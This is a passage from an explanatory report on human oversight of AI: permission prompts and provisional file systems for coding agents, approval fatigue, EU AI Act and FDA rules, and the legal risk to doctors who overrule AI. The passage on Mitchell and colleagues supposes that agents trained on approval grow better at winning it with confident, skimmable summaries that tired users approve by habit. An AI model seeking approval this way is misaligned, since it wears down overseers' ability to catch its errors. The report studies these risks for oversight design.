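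YoloFS, a system by Zhong and colleagues, postpones most of the user's decisions until the effects are known. The agent works on a provisional version of the files. At the end, the user sees which files it added, changed, renamed or deleted, and decides whether to make the changes permanent. The system prompts the user during the work mainly for actions that can't be undone, such as reading a secret. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other 3, the user could still reject the changes. These tests don't show whether a tired user would notice a harmful deletion in the final list.

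A language model can also use a description of a command's effects to decide whether to approve the command, as in *Shall We Approve?* (2026). The user then answers fewer prompts but gets less practice at judging what agents do.

### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that better prompts and records are necessary but not enough, because using agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: operators get less practice as machines do more, yet they must still take over when something goes wrong.

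On their account, a person who works with an agent must both complete the task and supervise the agent, which produces plans and actions faster than anyone can review them. The person starts to approve requests out of habit and, by doing less of the underlying work, gradually loses some of the knowledge needed to recognize a bad step.

Mitchell and colleagues fear that training could make this worse. If developers treat approval as a sign of good work during training, tired users will reward agents for confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Later versions would then be better at winning approval, and users would have even less reason to think before approving. They describe this as a possible feedback loop and don't measure it in a deployed agent.

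Their remedies include having users record their own view first, grouping related actions into one review, planting known errors, rotating staff and requiring regular work without AI. They acknowledge that measuring how attentively people supervise is a form of workplace surveillance. They also address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent acts and the person must keep track of a plan in progress.

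The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have stopped approving each step and started watching for signs of trouble, which could be a better use of their attention.

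The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the extra interruptions may replace rejections. Someone who has switched off prompts can no longer reject an action when asked, so interrupting is the main way left to object. Experienced users may also give agents harder tasks that need more correction, and the figures don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments, such as before an agent deletes a file. The rise in automatic approval isn't clear evidence of fatigue either. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published by The Greek Courier and reproducing Anthropic's text, raises the possibility that some users are just changing a default setting to suit their preferences.

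The evidence that attention fades during a long run of prompts is fairly good. The claim that overseers lose lasting skill is much less certain, because none of these studies of permission prompts followed the same people for long enough to test it. Researchers could follow developers for a year and plant harmless test prompts late in the day and after a week's holiday. If catch rates recovered after the holiday, fatigue would be the more likely cause. If the rates kept falling from one holiday to the next, Mitchell and colleagues would have a much stronger case for lasting skill loss.

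## What European and American rules ask of explanations

Companies that build coding agents largely decide for themselves what a permission prompt shows. Lawmakers and regulators have written more rules for AI that affects people's health, jobs or legal rights, including the European Union's AI Act, which covers many sectors, and the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) guidance on software that advises clinicians.

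### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's oversight duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Some are regulated products or safety components of such products, including many medical devices (Annex I). Others have a use listed in Annex III, such as education, credit scoring or asylum. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it, such as a hospital or bank.

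Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, lists five things that overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much (automation bias)
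- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for police and border authorities.

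The worked example can be used to estimate the effect of a second check. If two checkers each accept 80% of right matches and 60% of wrong ones, and they judge independently, both will accept 64% of the right matches and 36% of the wrong ones. That raises d′ only from 0.59 to 0.72 but moves the threshold from −0.55 to 0, so the pair is mainly stricter than one person. The gain would be smaller if the same convincing false match fooled both checkers.

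Article 13 covers what providers must tell deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the provider's instructions must state the system's accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce it. Where relevant, they must also describe how well the system works for particular groups of people and how to interpret its output.

Article 86 gives the person affected by a decision, not the overseer, a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right applies only to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers Annex III systems other than those for critical infrastructure. If a doctor read a patient's scan with an AI regulated only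 as a medical device, the patient would therefore have no right to an explanation under this article.

### When the duties apply

Most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law took effect six days earlier and postponed them. Under the amended *Article 113*, Articles 13 and 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) says the duties were delayed partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late.

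The right to an explanation in Article 86 was not postponed, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk were postponed, so a court may have to decide whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

### Whether awareness is the right thing to require

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They have two main criticisms of its awareness duty.

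The first is that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the right ones. Article 14 makes providers responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, but the bias occurs at the deployer's workplace. The provider controls the instructions and the design of the screen, which is one cause of the bias. The deployer controls most of the other causes, which include tiredness, workload, poor training and a lack of accountability. Providers may also treat the duty as a notification requirement and just add a paragraph about automation bias to the manual. That warning would do little for an overseer with four minutes per case, since even 20 hours of training did not fully protect the physicians in Pakistan.

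The duty is also hard to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, and it is rarely possible to tell from one bad decision that bias caused it. Re-creating the oversight process as an experiment after something has gone wrong would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could review the warnings that overseers received or check the logs for suspiciously fast approvals.

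Sometimes there is no agreed right answer to compare the decision with. In one of their examples, a provider treats a hiring tool as fair if it selects women at a rate at least 80% of the rate for men. The tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. An overseer might still reasonably consider this fair, so approving the result doesn't prove automation bias.

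They also warn of the opposite mistake, in which providers could try to comply by making overseers more doubtful about everything. Overseers would then reject good advice, which would harm the deployer and the people affected. In the terms of the worked example, this would move the threshold for accepting advice without improving discrimination, the ability to tell good advice from bad.

Awareness of automation bias is only one part of the duty in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires *effective* oversight and explicitly covers interface design. Providers can meet the duty partly by identifying measures for deployers to carry out. Article 26(2) separately requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A regulator could therefore object to a confusing screen or an overloaded reviewer even if everyone involved knew about automation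 bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier accept much of this. They argue that Article 14 should require measures that reduce bias, and that technical standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI. Their criticism therefore applies most strongly to a narrow reading of the awareness duty, and nobody yet knows which reading regulators will adopt.

Regulators could also partly avoid the problem of proving that bias caused a particular decision by asking for evidence, before the system goes on sale, that overseers catch its errors. This would work for scans with a confirmed diagnosis, but not for contested questions such as what counts as fair hiring. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing every oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers would require something so costly.

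The reply also doesn't help with systems that aren't classified as high-risk. A provider can decide that an Annex III system poses no significant risk, for example because it isn't meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper review. But because of automation bias, a tool meant only to support a decision can end up determining it. Laux and Ruschemeier propose requiring providers to consider automation bias before they claim this exception.

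### The FDA's guidance on decision support

American law treats explanations differently. Since 2016, some software that advises clinicians has fallen outside the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes how the agency interprets this exemption. The latest version of this nonbinding guidance is dated 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued three weeks earlier.

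Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the document, sets out four criteria. To be exempt, software must:

1. not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing
2. work with medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines
3. support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment
4. let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it

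Allowing review of the reasoning is therefore a condition for avoiding device regulation, not a general duty. An AI that analyzes mammograms fails the first criterion, however good its explanations are. Software that fails a criterion can still be sold, but its developer may first need FDA clearance or approval.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state who the software is for and what data it needs. They should describe in plain language how it works and how well it performed in tests. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and anything unknown, such as a missing test result. The FDA advises developers to put the most important information first and avoid overloading the reader.

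The FDA counts errors of both commission and omission as automation bias. It says the bias grows when a decision is urgent, because clinicians don't have time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion for exemption from device regulation. For example, a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart problems could avoid regulation, but one that predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours could not.

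Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA moved the limit on time-critical software from the third criterion to the fourth but still didn't define "time critical". The definition matters because a decision can get very little attention even when it isn't medically urgent. The FDA lists drug-allergy and drug-interaction warnings among the functions that can be exempt, yet prescribers in Alabama overrode nearly all their allergy alerts.

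Enough time doesn't guarantee an independent judgment either, as the heart-sound experiment showed. The FDA's position on urgent decisions is reasonable, but the evidence doesn't support assuming that a clinician with time and a clear explanation will use both to check the advice.

The 2026 guidance is also less strict about how software frames its advice. Software that gives a single specific recommendation would normally fail the third criterion, while software that gives a list of options can meet it. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Developers therefore don't have to pad a clear answer with implausible alternatives. However, the software's analysis may determine which options look appropriate, and a clinician who sees only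 one diagnosis has to think of the others unaided.

More rules may follow. In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

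### What the rules would need to measure

Both sets of rules mainly specify what overseers should receive or be able to do, and neither sets a minimum share of errors they must catch. The FDA says only that developers may "in some cases" need usability tests to check whether clinicians can review a recommendation independently. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that ordinary compliance tests can't easily assess whether human oversight is effective.

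| Rule | What someone must provide | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Instructions that state the AI's accuracy and limits | Overseers reject more wrong outputs in the situations the instructions warn about |
| Article 14 | A system that people can understand, interpret and override | Overseers reject wrong outputs and accept right ones at their normal workload |
| Article 86 | An explanation for the person affected | People challenge wrong decisions and get them corrected |
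| FDA's fourth criterion | The basis for each recommendation | Clinicians tell right recommendations from wrong ones better than they do without it |

An explanation can reduce the number of errors an overseer catches, as in the worked example. A provider could still document such an explanation thoroughly, and Article 13 would require the provider to report the AI's accuracy but not the share of errors the overseer catches.

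Much of the required information is the same for every case, so it can't show which answers are wrong. Information that applies to particular cases is more useful. If the instructions say that a system performs poorly on patients over 80, an overseer can check those patients more carefully. The FDA recommends noting when a blood test is missing, which can help in the same way.

Explanations under Article 86 could help applicants find errors that the overseer can't see, because applicants know their own circumstances. An applicant who was refused a loan may notice that the bank used the wrong income. But people are unlikely to challenge mistakes in their favour, and many, like most defendants in the Los Angeles debt cases, won't respond.

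Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means, comes closer to measuring what people do. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the final loan decision depended decisively on an automated score, even though a person formally had the power to decide. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could follow the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under this test. But the test concerns how much influence the score has, not whether people catch its mistakes. It would treat decisions as automated if a loan officer always followed the score, even an excellent one, but might not if the officer overrode it at random.

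Measuring how many errors overseers catch is feasible, but it takes a large test. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new explanation raises the share of wrong outputs that overseers reject from 40% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, overseers would need to review nearly 400 wrong outputs with the new explanation and as many without it. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, each group would need about 7,700 decisions. Planting errors would make the test much shorter. The developer would also have to count how often overseers rejected correct outputs. A company that sells a product to hundreds of hospitals could run such a test more easily than a single hospital could.

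### Legal risk for doctors who overrule an AI

The right to override an AI is less useful if using it exposes the overseer to a lawsuit. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an experiment that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues ran with mock jurors and published in *NEJM AI*. The jurors considered two malpractice cases in which a radiologist had missed an abnormality on a scan. One patient suffered brain damage from a bleed, and the other died of lung cancer.

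When the AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the brain case and 78.7% in the cancer case. In both cases, fewer jurors did so when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Bettelheim gives no percentages for that comparison, so these figures alone don't show how much the disagreement mattered. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they also learned the AI's error rate.

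The jurors' reaction is partly sensible, because a careful radiologist might have been able to spot a bleed that an AI spotted. But if the AI also flags many healthy patients, its flag is much weaker evidence that the radiologist was careless, and jurors can't take this into account unless someone tells them. An error rate may therefore be useful in court even though a doctor can't use it to identify which flags are false.

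In both cases, the doctor missed a disease that the AI had found, so they don't show how jurors would treat a doctor who followed wrong advice. Mock jurors also may not decide as real ones would. Still, such verdicts could encourage doctors to follow an AI's warnings. A doctor who orders a scan because of a false alarm seldom faces a serious lawsuit, while one who dismisses a true alarm leaves a record that the AI was right.

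A simple model shows why a better explanation may not change this. If p is the chance that the AI's warning is right, dismissing it is the better choice when:

p ÷ (1 − p) < cost of an unnecessary scan ÷ cost of a missed disease

Suppose an unnecessary scan harms the patient by 5 points and a missed disease by 100. To serve the patient's interests, the doctor should dismiss any warning with less than about a 5% chance of being right. But the doctor may lose only half a point by ordering an unnecessary scan and 100 by losing a lawsuit. To protect themselves, the doctor should dismiss only warnings with less than about a 0.5% chance of being right.

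Suppose a good explanation shows that a flaw in the image caused a warning, which has only a 2% chance of being right. The doctor understands this and orders the scan anyway. The explanation has improved the doctor's judgment but not the decision, so a study that counted only decisions would record this as overreliance. Bernstein warns of this kind of "defensive medicine", which raises costs and worries patients.

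A persuasive explanation could even increase the pressure on doctors to agree with the AI. If the AI's written argument that a patient has a bleed is in the patient's record, a lawyer could read it to the jury. The doctor's reasons for rejecting it may be much shorter or missing.

Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* that the American Medical Association called in November for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients. A law that protected only doctors who followed wrong advice would make agreeing with the AI even safer for them legally, because doctors who rejected right advice could still be held liable. Protecting carefully documented overrides would reduce that imbalance. Bernstein and colleagues also found that double-checking an AI's results could lower a doctor's legal risk, but Bettelheim notes that doctors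 may not have time to do it.
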